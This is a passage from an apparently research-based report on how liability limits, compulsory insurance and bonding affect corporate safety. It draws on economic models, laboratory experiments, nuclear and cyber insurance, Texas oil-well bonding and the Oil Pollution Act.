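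Under most policies, customers also forfeit their cover if they don't take reasonable steps to limit the loss after an accident, according to a Cato Institute article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. This term gives a company a reason to respond well to an accident, which a deductible does not. It gives the company less reason to buy equipment in advance that would make an accident less severe, unless the insurer also asks for such equipment.

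### Premiums for losses a company could never pay

A premium can make a judgment-proof company take into account losses far larger than its assets. In another of Shavell's examples, an injurer with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the injurer expects to pay $1,000. A $500,000 policy, priced at the insurer's expected payout, costs $5,000.

Suppose the injurer is a company that could spend $400 a year on a precaution that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% and so prevents $1,000 of expected harm. An uninsured company would save only $100, so it would not buy the precaution. If the company has the policy and the insurer can see the precaution, the premium falls by $500, so the company buys it.

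If the insurer cannot see whether the company takes the precaution, the premium is $5,000 either way. The company has only $95,000 left to lose, so the precaution is worth $95 to it, slightly less than it would be without insurance.

The premium covers only what the insurer might have to pay. If an accident would do $10 million of harm instead of $1 million, the policy would still cost $5,000. The $400 precaution would still earn a $500 discount, although it would now prevent $10,000 of expected harm. A measure that reduced the harm from $10 million to $1 million would earn no discount, because the insurer would pay $500,000 in either case. With the policy, the company takes into account about $595,000 of harm instead of $100,000, but it still ignores any harm above that amount.

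The company would not choose to buy this policy, because it expects to pay $5,950 a year with it (the premium plus a 1% chance of losing its remaining $95,000) and only $1,000 without it. The extra money would mostly protect the victims, so the companies whose incentives insurance could improve most are also the least likely to buy it unless the law requires them to.

### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

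A government could instead bar companies from a dangerous business unless they have enough assets of their own. Shavell compares this rule with the usual form of compulsory insurance, which requires a company's assets and insurance coverage to add up to a set amount.

If insurers can observe care, the best insurance rule always does better than the best asset rule. An asset rule excludes the poorest companies but does not change the behavior of those it admits. A company with $300,000 that could do $1 million of harm takes only as much care as is worthwhile to protect its $300,000. An insurance rule that requires $1 million of coverage makes the company take as much care as if it had $1 million.

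Compulsory insurance can also be better than an asset rule at selecting who takes part in an activity. In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm regardless of care, so the expected harm is $10,000. (The amounts here and in the next example are Shavell's, scaled to thousands of dollars.) Two-thirds of people would gain $5,000 from the activity and the rest would gain $15,000, so only the second group should take part. To deter the first group, an asset rule must require $50,000, since anyone with less expects to pay under $5,000 in damages. But that also excludes people in the second group who have less than $50,000. Compulsory cover for the full harm costs $10,000, which deters the first group but admits anyone in the second who can pay the premium.

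An asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance if insurers cannot observe care. Suppose people with $50,000 in assets can reduce the risk of a $100,000 accident from 15% to 10% through effort they value at $2,490. Without insurance, taking care reduces their expected loss by $2,500, so they do it. If they must pay even a $500 premium, they have less to lose and the saving falls to $2,475, so they stop. Because these amounts are so close, the example shows that compulsory insurance can reduce care, but not that the effect is large. In his survey of liability, Shavell adds that banning liability insurance could even improve care in these conditions.

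The risk of excluding people who cannot afford the premium matters less for companies. Shavell notes that a firm can borrow against its future profits to pay for insurance, so a premium that reflects the true risk should not stop a worthwhile business. He concludes that compulsory insurance against the full harm is desirable for firms that endanger strangers, provided insurers can observe how much care the firms take.

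Shavell's model covers measures that prevent accidents, and its best asset requirement is always below the harm from an accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework the model for measures that make accidents less severe, where an injurer takes either full care or none. They find that the best requirement may exceed the harm a careful injurer would cause.

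In the earlier severity example, the safety measure cut the harm to $4 billion, but only companies that stood to lose at least $6 billion would buy it. A regulator that required $4 billion in assets would admit companies that skipped the measure and could then cause $10 billion of harm. Kim and Koh also find that a regulator should require a higher amount if insurance counts toward it. As in the original model, the insurance rule does better than the asset rule when insurers can observe care.

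### The dispute over insurers as regulators

How well compulsory insurance works depends on whether insurers actually monitor their customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can often regulate risk better than governments because they have better information and a financial reason to use it. An insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce losses can require its customers to adopt it, lower its premiums and win business.

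Their Cato Institute article gives many examples of insurers working to reduce losses. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers wrote many of the fire standards that builders and lawmakers later adopted. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills. The article also cites evidence that experience rating by workers' compensation insurers has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. But most of these examples involve frequent losses, which give insurers plenty of claims to learn from.

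Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers' measures, such as deductibles and inspections, mainly offset the moral hazard that insurance itself creates and seldom make customers safer than they would be without insurance. They attribute this partly to competition. As Trout (2025) explains their argument in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can offer a lower premium because it did not bear the cost.

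The two sides partly disagree about how careful companies would be without insurance. A rich, well-run company that faces full liability already has good reason to be careful, so an insurer can do little more than offset the carelessness its own policy encourages. A company that could never pay for its worst accident has much more room to improve. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, builds a framework around this point. He first asks what makes companies too careless without insurance, then whether insurers can correct it.

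The causes of carelessness include too few assets, overconfidence, competitive pressure and the hope of a government bailout. Trout expects these to matter most for rare disasters that harm strangers, because strangers, unlike customers, cannot punish a company for an unsafe product. Insurers are more likely to correct the problem when they cover a few large companies, specialize in one industry and face little competition. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have the best record. Large policies help too. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

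The studies that Trout cites fit this pattern fairly well. Some found that insurance for frequent, minor pollution made matters worse, while others found that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. A study of Texas oil drillers suggests that compulsory insurance can improve safety. However, the framework rests mostly on theory and does not estimate the size of these effects.

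The liability rule also matters, because a liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout favors strict liability because it leaves less to argue about in court. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might oppose better safety research, since a higher industry standard would make more of its customers negligent. In the basic model without insurance, negligence was the better rule for a company with limited assets, but close monitoring by an insurer weakens that advantage.

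### Nuclear insurance in the United States

Nuclear power nearly meets the conditions under which the framework predicts insurers will do well. In the industry's early years, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, directed claims to that insurance and promised government money for larger losses.

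Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry, so coverage now comes in two layers. The operator of each site buys the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. If damages from an accident exceed that policy's limit, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to the second layer, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The law caps liability at the total of the two layers and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further harm.

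Only the first layer's premium depends on how safe the plant is. An operator whose reactor fails owes the same share of the second layer as every other operator. If 100 reactors shared a $10 billion layer, for example, the failed reactor's owner would pay $100 million and the other operators would pay the remaining $9.9 billion. This gives operators a strong reason to care how others run their plants.

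According to Trout, ANI employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects the plants and uses the results to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. The industry also has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Its inspections focus on threats to the plant such as fire and equipment failure. A severe reactor accident would destroy the owner's plant as well as endanger the public, so many precautions protect both.

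ANI's ratings correlate with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. Trout describes a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The leading government study of the time estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

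It is much harder to tell whether the insurers made the plants safer. Their ratings might match the regulator's reports because both are accurate, or because the insurers read the reports. Every commercial reactor has both an insurer and a federal regulator that can shut it down, so researchers can't study plants that are insured but unregulated. They also can't easily use changes over time, because regulators and the industry both tightened their oversight after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

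Even when an insurer inspects well, its premiums don't reflect losses above the policy limit. Trout notes that ANI's maximum coverage, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than it was in 1957. ANI's policy limits protect its members from a catastrophic loss.

### Cyber insurance

Insurers have had less obvious influence over computer security, where they compete for many customers and attackers keep changing their methods. A company's security also depends on its suppliers and software, which its insurer may know little about.

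Cyber insurance has still been profitable. In 2017, WannaCry caused about $60 million of insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, but the industry's loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) was only 32.4% that year. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers price the total risk well, but points out that it is little evidence of whether they can tell careful customers from careless ones. Low coverage limits and exclusions for the worst events also contributed to the profits.

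Some of what cyber insurers do may increase harm. Trout cites a finding by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers reduce their customers' liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. This lowers insurers' costs without preventing attacks. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham concluded in 2021 that new data tools had done little to change how insurers behave.

Some evidence suggests that insurance can encourage prevention. A commentary in Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. This is plausible because the measure is cheap, easy for insurers to check and useful against common attacks. However, it does not show that insurers could get companies to prepare for a rare attack that disables thousands of them at once.

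### Why insurers avoid rare, novel and correlated losses

An insurer learns very little about a rare risk from its own claims. Suppose it covers 100 companies for 10 years and none has a disaster. The chance of this is 82% if each company's annual risk is 1 in 5,000, 37% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 14% if it is 1 in 500. The insurer therefore cannot rule out any of these risk levels, although the correct premium for the highest is ten times the premium for the lowest.

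Correlated losses make insurance more expensive, and better data would not solve this problem. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% annual chance of a $10 million claim, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. When the accidents are independent, the total will very rarely exceed $200 million. If a shared flaw makes all the customers fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs access to far more money and has to charge its customers for keeping it available.

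An insurer may not realize that it is exposed to a new kind of risk. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of coverage.

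Life insurers had models of epidemics and coped fairly well with the Covid-19 pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some that had assumed their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Trout concludes that insurers can price a known risk even when they are unsure of its size, but fail badly when they have not thought of the risk.

Long delays between harm and claims further weaken the incentive to prevent losses. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the mass lawsuits came decades later. By the time such claims arrive, the company responsible may no longer exist, and even if it does, raising its premium can't change what it did.

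Insurers can model how a disaster might happen instead of relying on past claims, as they do for hurricanes. This is expensive, and they often exclude the risk or set a low limit instead. Many are now doing so with AI. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An exclusion removes the risk from the premium, so the insured company gets no discount for reducing it.

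Insurers can also pool a risk, as ANI's members do, so that no single insurer bears the whole loss. A pool can afford specialist inspectors, without the risk that a rival will benefit from its safety work. For both nuclear accidents and terrorism, however, the government had to intervene before insurers would offer enough cover.

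## Laboratory experiments on liability and accident prevention

The models' predictions are hard to check in the field because outsiders rarely see what a company spends on safety, and accident records seldom show which precautions it considered and rejected. In a laboratory, researchers can set the price of a precaution, the chance of an accident and the amount an injurer must pay, then change one of these and see what people do. But the participants are usually students playing for a few euros. Guerra and Parisi (2024) note in *Are Individual Care Investments Affected by Past Accident Experiences?* that researchers have run only a few such experiments.

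### Paying to reduce a 5% risk

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that closely follows the basic model. The participants were 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany. Most of them earned a stake by adding up numbers, so that they would think of the money as their own. Each student then made decisions as an injurer with 40 units of money (six units were worth a euro). In each of five rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would cost another student everything. The injurer could pay 1 unit to cut that chance to 1%. Everyone then played five more rounds with a new partner.

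In some sessions the victim had 30 units to lose, which the injurer could always repay in full. In others the victim had 50, more than the injurer could ever repay. The table shows how often students paid for the precaution.

| Rule | Harm of 30 units | Harm of 50 units | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 70% |

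Liability made students more careful, and the small difference between the two liability rules could easily be due to chance. Whether the injurer could fully compensate the victim made no significant difference under either rule.

The model predicts this result, so it does not show that liability limits don't matter. Under strict liability, paying 1 unit lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, which is worthwhile for anyone who stands to lose more than 25 units (1 / 0.04). All injurers were above that threshold, since they stood to lose 30 units in the sessions with the smaller harm and between 35 and 40 in the others. Those who could not fully compensate the victim had more to lose than those who could. The choice was also all or nothing, so a student with a slightly weaker incentive could not spend slightly less.

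A proper test of the limit would need poorer injurers. The wealth threshold under negligence is only 20 units, because a careful injurer avoids all liability. A selfish injurer with between 20 and 25 units should therefore pay for the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Angelova and colleagues did not test anyone in that range.

The model also predicts that selfish injurers will never pay without liability and always pay with it, but liability raised the rate of payment by only 16 to 20 percentage points. Many students evidently cared about the victim. Without liability, those who rated themselves as more selfish paid less often. Liability seems to have worked mainly by getting selfish students to pay as often as the others.

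### Limited and unlimited liability compared

In *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (2016), Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter compared limited and unlimited liability in an experiment with 160 students at the University of Strasbourg. In each of ten rounds, an injurer had 80 units and could spend 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of them on prevention. The chance of an accident at these levels was 87%, 59%, 38%, 22% and 9%, respectively. An accident cost the victim 90 units. Under limited liability, the injurer paid whatever remained of the 80 units. Under unlimited liability, the injurer paid the full 90, if necessary from a separate payment of 100 units for taking part.

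Students spent more on precautions when their liability was limited, an average of 33 units compared with 23.4 when it was not. This is because of an effect Beard identified, in which money an injurer spends on precautions is no longer available to the victim.

An injurer can cut the risk of an accident from 59% to 38% by spending 40 units instead of 20. Under unlimited liability, the extra 20 units would save an expected 18.9 units in damages, so they aren't worth spending. Under limited liability, the injurer has only 60 units left to lose, so the expected saving falls to 12.6. But the injurer bears the cost of the extra 20 units only if there is no accident, which has a 62% chance, so the expected cost is 12.4 units and the spending is just worthwhile.

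This result depends on accidents being very common, because Beard's effect is negligible when they are rare. The experiment therefore confirms that a limit can increase care, but not that it does so for rare disasters.

In other sessions, the injurers didn't know the exact odds. They saw five possible sets of odds, with the risk at zero spending ranging from 77% to 97%, and learned that the middle set was the most likely. Average spending was then 28.9 units under unlimited liability and 28.5 under limited liability, so the difference between the rules disappeared. Uncertainty increased spending under unlimited liability and reduced it under limited liability, although the evidence for the reduction was weaker. Each condition had only 40 students, so these results are weak evidence for any general claim about how companies treat new and poorly understood risks.

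### Spending to make accidents less severe

*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021) reports an experiment in which a liability limit led to too little spending on reducing harm. Two players represented firms that jointly polluted, as two factories on the same river might. The harm was certain, but each firm could spend money to reduce it. Each was liable for half the damage, up to the value of its assets.

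Garcia and colleagues found that firms unable to pay their share spent too little. This supports the prediction that a low limit discourages measures that reduce the severity of harm, although in this experiment everyone knew the harm would occur.

A solvent firm spent too much on safety when its partner was insolvent. *Several liability with sequential care* reports a similar reaction in an experiment where spending made an accident less likely. When the second player to act was insolvent, the first spent too much to avoid the harm. A richer company may therefore make up for some of a poorer one's neglect, but only where both can control the same risk.

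Garcia and colleagues also compared two rules for dividing liability between two firms. Under joint and several liability, a solvent firm must cover what the other cannot pay. Under the alternative, each firm pays only its own half. When at least one firm was insolvent, the alternative produced better results overall, even though victims received less compensation.

In *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, Pannequin and Ropaul studied spending to reduce the severity of accidents when injurers could pay for all the harm and sometimes buy insurance. Their 122 subjects, tested near Paris, each had 10,000 units and faced a 10% risk of an accident that would cost them the full amount. They could spend up to 1,000 units to reduce this loss. Spending 400 units, the efficient amount, would reduce it to 4,200.

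Under strict liability without insurance, participants spent more than 400 units in 51% of decisions. When insurance was available, they did so in only 28%, and they spent too little in most decisions. In sessions where the risk might be 0%, 10% or 20%, the share of decisions above 400 units fell from 69% to 29%.

The insurance gave the subjects no good reason to spend less on precautions. It cost a tenth of the amount covered, which is the fair price for a 10% risk. Someone who took no precautions would pay 1,000 units to insure the full 10,000. Someone who spent 400 on precautions could insure the remaining loss for 420, for a total of 820. Many subjects seem to have treated insurance as a substitute for precautions even though precautions made it cheaper. If companies do the same, lower premiums for smaller potential losses may not persuade them to do enough to limit severity, and insurers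 may have to require those measures.

The negligence rule worked better in this experiment. Subjects who spent at least 400 units owed nothing, and most chose exactly 400, with or without insurance. Angelova and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter in which subjects kept close to the required standard for 35 rounds under negligence, but spent too much at first and too little later under strict liability. It may be easier to follow a clear standard than to calculate expected losses. A company dealing with a new hazard may have no such standard, or may dispute what the standard requires.

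### Concern for the victim

Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, tested whether it matters who receives the injurer's payment. In Bonn, 154 injurers each had 750 points and could spend up to 240 of them to reduce the chance of an accident from 100% to as little as 20%. An accident cost the victim 300 points. The injurer then paid nothing, paid the victim 270 points in damages, or paid a 270-point fine that went to a charity.

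A selfish injurer would spend nothing with no liability and 45 points under either the fine or damages. Injurers actually spent an average of 49 points with no liability, 99 with the fine and 125 with damages. They may have spent less under the fine than under damages because they regretted an accident less when a good cause benefited from it. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers shared the fines among all the participants, and injurers spent 116 points under the fine and 106 under damages, which is not a significant difference.

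Baumann and colleagues ran the experiment online, with injurers and victims taking part at different times, to test whether some of this generosity came from sharing a room with the victim. Injurers who owed damages still spent 118 points on average.

However, generosity cost injurers little in the experiment. Given the odds, an injurer who spent 120 points instead of 45 gave up about 16 points on average, or 31 euro cents. A company might have to give up millions of dollars to do the same, and its managers would be spending the shareholders' money.

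Liability can also affect behavior by signaling that an action is wrong. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, let players take an action that benefited them but cost three other people a total of 12 units. In some sessions, injurers had to pay for the harm only half the time. The expected payment was then 6 units, too little to deter a selfish player, much like a cap at half the harm. Players still gave more weight to other people's losses than they did with no law, and they caused less wasteful harm. Liability may therefore still influence behavior even when a limit removes the financial reason for care, at least when the person who decides also causes the harm.

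### From the laboratory to rare disasters

The table shows how far these experiments are from the conditions of a rare disaster.

| Experiment | Chance of an accident | What spending reduced | Could the harm exceed what the injurer paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | 1% or 5% | Likelihood | Yes, in half the sessions, but the precaution was still worth buying under liability |
| Lampach and colleagues | 9% to 87% when known | Likelihood | Yes, under limited liability |
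| Baumann and colleagues | 20% to 100% | Likelihood | Yes, by a tenth under damages or fines |
| Pannequin and Ropaul | 10%, or an unknown 0% to 20% | Severity | Not under strict liability |
| Garcia and colleagues | Certain | Severity | Yes, if a firm was insolvent |

None of the experiments asked people to spend money on a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. There is no safe way to extrapolate to such risks from results at 1%, because people's worry doesn't shrink in proportion to the odds. They may treat a very small risk as zero or worry about it far more than the odds justify.

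How much weight people give a rare event depends partly on how they learn about it. They tend to give it too much weight when they read the odds, and too little when they learn from repeated trials in which it seldom or never happens. Psychologists who study choices between gambles call this the description-experience gap. Most of the liability experiments stated the odds, and Angelova and colleagues also provided an on-screen calculator. A company with a hazardous plant has only its engineers' estimates and perhaps decades without an accident to go on. The experiments may therefore overstate how much attention companies pay to rare risks.

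Experiments conflict on whether people become more careful after an accident. Guerra and Parisi found no significant effect of past accidents in data from 200 students in Valencia, although injurers who had earlier played the victim spent more on prevention. Angelova and colleagues also found no effect. However, students in the Strasbourg experiment spent more after a round with an accident, and participants in Pannequin and Ropaul's experiment who had already had accidents were more likely to choose the efficient amount. If companies also need accidents to keep them careful, they will neglect the rarest kinds most.

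Experiments with students can show whether people understand a rule and whether they care about strangers when precautions cost little. They are a poor guide to how much a company would spend, because a company can hire experts to work out its expected losses and may face competitors who spend less. Recruiting professionals would solve only part of the problem, because the losses in the experiment would still be too small. For a precaution that eliminates a 1 in 1,000 risk to be worth even one euro to the person buying it, the accident must cost that person 1,000 euros, far more than researchers can take from someone who came to earn 15.

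## Statistical studies of liability and safety in oil and industrial pollution

Companies have far more at stake than students in laboratory experiments, but economists cannot assign companies to different liability rules. Instead, they study cases in which a legislature or court changed how much some companies must pay for harm, and compare those companies with others or with themselves before the change. The clearest results come from small oil drillers in Texas.

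### Compulsory insurance for Texas oil drillers

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to hold a bond, a form of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the operator cannot. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to study what happens when judgment-proof companies, which have too little money to pay for the damage they cause, lose some of their protection from liability. In the six years before the rule took effect, a fifth of Texas operators earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas, and four-fifths earned less than about $1.05 million (in 2010 dollars). A small operator could abandon a well, declare bankruptcy and leave the state to clean up.

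Insurers based each operator's premium on its finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Operators had to comply when they next renewed their annual licenses, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the industry, assigns the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare bonded and unbonded operators in the same month, as well as the whole industry before and after the change.

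Among companies already producing before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left the industry in the year the rule changed, compared with 17% the year before and 8% the year after. The exit rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7% that year. Across all operators, the rule added five or six percentage points to an annual exit rate of about 10%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

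Other companies took over many of the better sites. In the year of the change, 13% of the higher-quality leases held by the smallest three-fifths of operators passed to an unrelated operator, compared with 4% in neighboring years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The smallest four-fifths of operators produced about 5% less once they had bonds, and some high-cost production that may have done more harm than good stopped. This supports the models' prediction that limited liability leads to too much dangerous work.

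Operators that quit also left the state fewer "orphan" wells, which are unplugged and can pollute the land and water around them. The number fell from about 16 a month before the rule to about three afterward. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% across the industry, and by a third among smaller operators when Boomhower gave more weight to those with more leases. Large operators showed no meaningful change, as the theory predicts for companies that could already pay for the harm they caused. This also makes a statewide trend in enforcement a less likely explanation for the decline.

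The operators that left included those with the worst records, which explains part of the improvement. Their exit makes the industry safer, but it does not show that a company spends more on safety when it has more to lose.

A blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well, is the outcome closest to a severe accident. The number of blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69% after the law passed. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so this figure covers the whole state and does not show whether small operators caused the fall. The fall is also measured from June 2001, nine months before any operator needed a bond under the new rule.

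Blowouts in neighboring Louisiana give some idea of what would have happened in Texas without the law. Compared with Louisiana, the blowout rate in Texas fell by 51%, but the standard error is so large that the data fit a true fall of anywhere from about 5% to 97%. The evidence on orphan wells is much stronger, but they are a routine problem rather than a disaster.

A bond raises an operator's effective limit only by the amount of the bond, which is often low. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that in 11 of them the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. The problem persists in Texas, where the estimated bill for orphan wells reached a record $202 million in May 2026 because the wells were deeper and more numerous and plugging had become more expensive (Cowan 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*).

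Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay for its cleanup. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells with low revenue change hands especially often and tend to go to companies with low revenue. Wells that change hands later produce about as much as other wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. Owners appear to be selling wells to avoid cleanup costs, although they may also be selling the wells that would have been hardest to plug under any owner.

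### Tanker spills before and after the Oil Pollution Act

The Texas law affected judgment-proof companies, which have too few assets to pay for all the damage they might cause. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the statutory limits on liability, so it should also have affected shipowners who could afford to pay more than the old limits.

The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports that tankers and barges had 18 spills of more than a million gallons in US waters between 1973 and 1990, about one a year, and none from 1991 to 1995. If such spills had continued independently at the old rate, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1%. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but it may not be due to higher liability limits either, because the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 did much more than raise them.

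The Act's best-known requirement was the double hull, a second layer of steel that can keep the oil in when a collision or grounding breaks the outer one. In its report, the National Research Council's committee expected double hulls to prevent four in five of the spills from such accidents once every tanker and barge had one. But the Act phased out single-hulled vessels between 1995 and 2015, so double hulls cannot explain the improvement of the early 1990s.

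Inspections are harder to rule out as an explanation. Gawande and Bohara (2005), in *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, count over forty changes to Coast Guard rules resulting from the Act. Several countries were also inspecting foreign ships more strictly, and oil companies had expanded their own checks on tankers before hiring them. The National Research Council committee thought government and industry programs like these were possibly the main reason for the change. People in the industry told the committee that shipowners had also become more aware of their liability, but the committee had no data to confirm this.

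The *Exxon Valdez* accident may have changed behavior even without a new law. According to Gawande and Bohara, Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for about $1 billion and spent another $2 billion on cleanup. A jury later awarded private claimants $5 billion more, which Exxon appealed. Tanker owners, who at the time could typically buy up to $700 million of pollution insurance, saw that one spill could cost several times that amount.

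In *OPA 90’s impact at reducing oil spills*, Homan and Steiner (2008) tried to separate the Act's effect on spills from other influences. They estimated how the yearly number of spills from 1976 to 2004 depended on oil traffic, the price of oil, and the number and average size of the world's tankers. They added a variable for the years after the Act and another for the share of tankers with double hulls.

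Homan and Steiner estimate that the Act reduced spills of more than 10,000 gallons by about 63%, apart from any effect of double hulls. With spills as small as 1,000 gallons included, their figures imply a reduction of about 45%. Double hulls also seemed to reduce spills, but their effect on the larger spills disappeared in the quarterly data.

The variable for the Act equals one in every year from 1991 and zero in earlier years, so it cannot separate the effect of higher liability from the effects of stricter inspections, new rules, the example of Exxon and anything else that changed around 1990. The main analysis has only 29 yearly observations and no comparison with spills in other countries' waters. Spills were also declining before the Act, although Homan and Steiner's other variables may account for some of that trend.

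Most of these spills may also have caused too little damage to reach the liability limit. A spill of 10,000 gallons is about 32 tons of oil, and Jin and Kite-Powell's figures imply average damage of about $40,000 per ton, or $1.3 million in total. The Act's lowest limit for tankers above 3,000 gross tons was $10 million. If liability did reduce spills at the smaller end of Homan and Steiner's range, it was probably because companies expected to pay more often or because a spill had become more embarrassing, rather than because the cap was higher.

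### The cost of the Act to oil producers

If higher liability gave companies a strong reason to spend more on safety, it should have cost them something. Maniloff (2018), in *An estimate of the producer cost of liability for oil spills*, looked for that cost among oil and gas producers after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act imposed liability on only some producers, and its timing depended on the *Exxon Valdez* accident, not on conditions in the oil fields. Maniloff estimated the resulting loss in producers' projected profits and found no evidence of a substantial cost.

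This finding undermines the argument that higher liability would ruin the industry. It fits Jin and Kite-Powell's report that the Act caused no significant fall in tanker supply or oil imports. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because Maniloff measured profits, not precautions. Producers may have found cheap ways to prevent spills, or they may have done very little.

The expected cost of a rare accident is also small, even when the accident would be ruinous. If an offshore well has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a spill that would cost its owner $75 million in damages, the Act's original cap, the expected cost is $7,500 a year, excluding cleanup. A study of profits would probably miss a cost that small, and the company's managers might too. Raising the cap tenfold would add at most $67,500 a year to the expected cost, however severe the spill.

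### Moving the risk to companies with few assets

A higher liability limit achieves little if companies can move the dangerous work to a business with no assets to lose. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that companies partly choose what assets they hold. In their model, shareholders who expect that an accident would bankrupt the company take its spare cash out as dividends, so that victims cannot claim it. This removes the extra spending on precautions that Beard describes and leaves only the weaker incentive to take care.

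Press reports describe companies looking for ways around the Oil Pollution Act. In July 1990, as Congress was completing the law, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an international oil company had transferred ownership of some of its cargoes to a firm controlled by Marc Rich, an oil trader and fugitive from American justice. Refiners began refusing to take ownership of oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and so bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in their own ships.

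Some shipping companies prepared to put each tanker in a separate company. By mid-1991, others were transferring oil to small "ferry" ships outside US waters instead of risking a large tanker. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM*, published that year, reported industry officials' warnings that some of these tactics could increase the risk of spills.

These reports show that companies considered evasion, but not how many went through with it. The only statistic van 't Veld and colleagues give is that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Ten of those eleven years came before the Act, so most of the increase may be unrelated to it.

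Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less of their shipping after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability. Brooks's explanation is that a nearly insolvent carrier has little to lose, so it takes less care and has more accidents, and some of the resulting claims may still reach the company that hired it. When that liability is high enough, the oil company does better to ship the oil itself and control the risk.

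In the doctoral dissertation *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, Wood used differences in state liability law to test a similar idea. Some states hold the owner of the oil liable for a spill as well as the owner of the ship. Tankers owned by major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports in those states. An oil company had little to gain there from using someone else's ship, because it would be liable whoever carried its cargo. The comparison could be misleading if the major companies have more refineries or terminals in those states.

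The press reports and Brooks's finding conflict less than they appear to. An independent shipowner who puts each tanker in its own company protects the rest of the fleet and keeps the same crews and managers, whereas an oil company that hires an outside carrier loses control over safety and may still be sued. Brooks's result shows that large companies do not always hand risky work to small ones, but it does not rule out evasion of liability by shipowners. The result also comes from a period just after Exxon's reputation had suffered, which may have made the other major oil companies keener to control their own shipments regardless of the law.

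### Small companies in other hazardous industries

Evasion may be easier when the harm takes years to appear. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied companies that became liable for illnesses among workers exposed to carcinogens. According to Alberini and Austin's description of the results in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), this liability may have led wealthier companies to spin off risky operations or subcontract them to small, judgment-proof ones. As with asbestos, a small company may have closed before the claims arrive. An oil spill is visible at once, so victims and the government can start seeking compensation while the companies involved are still in business.

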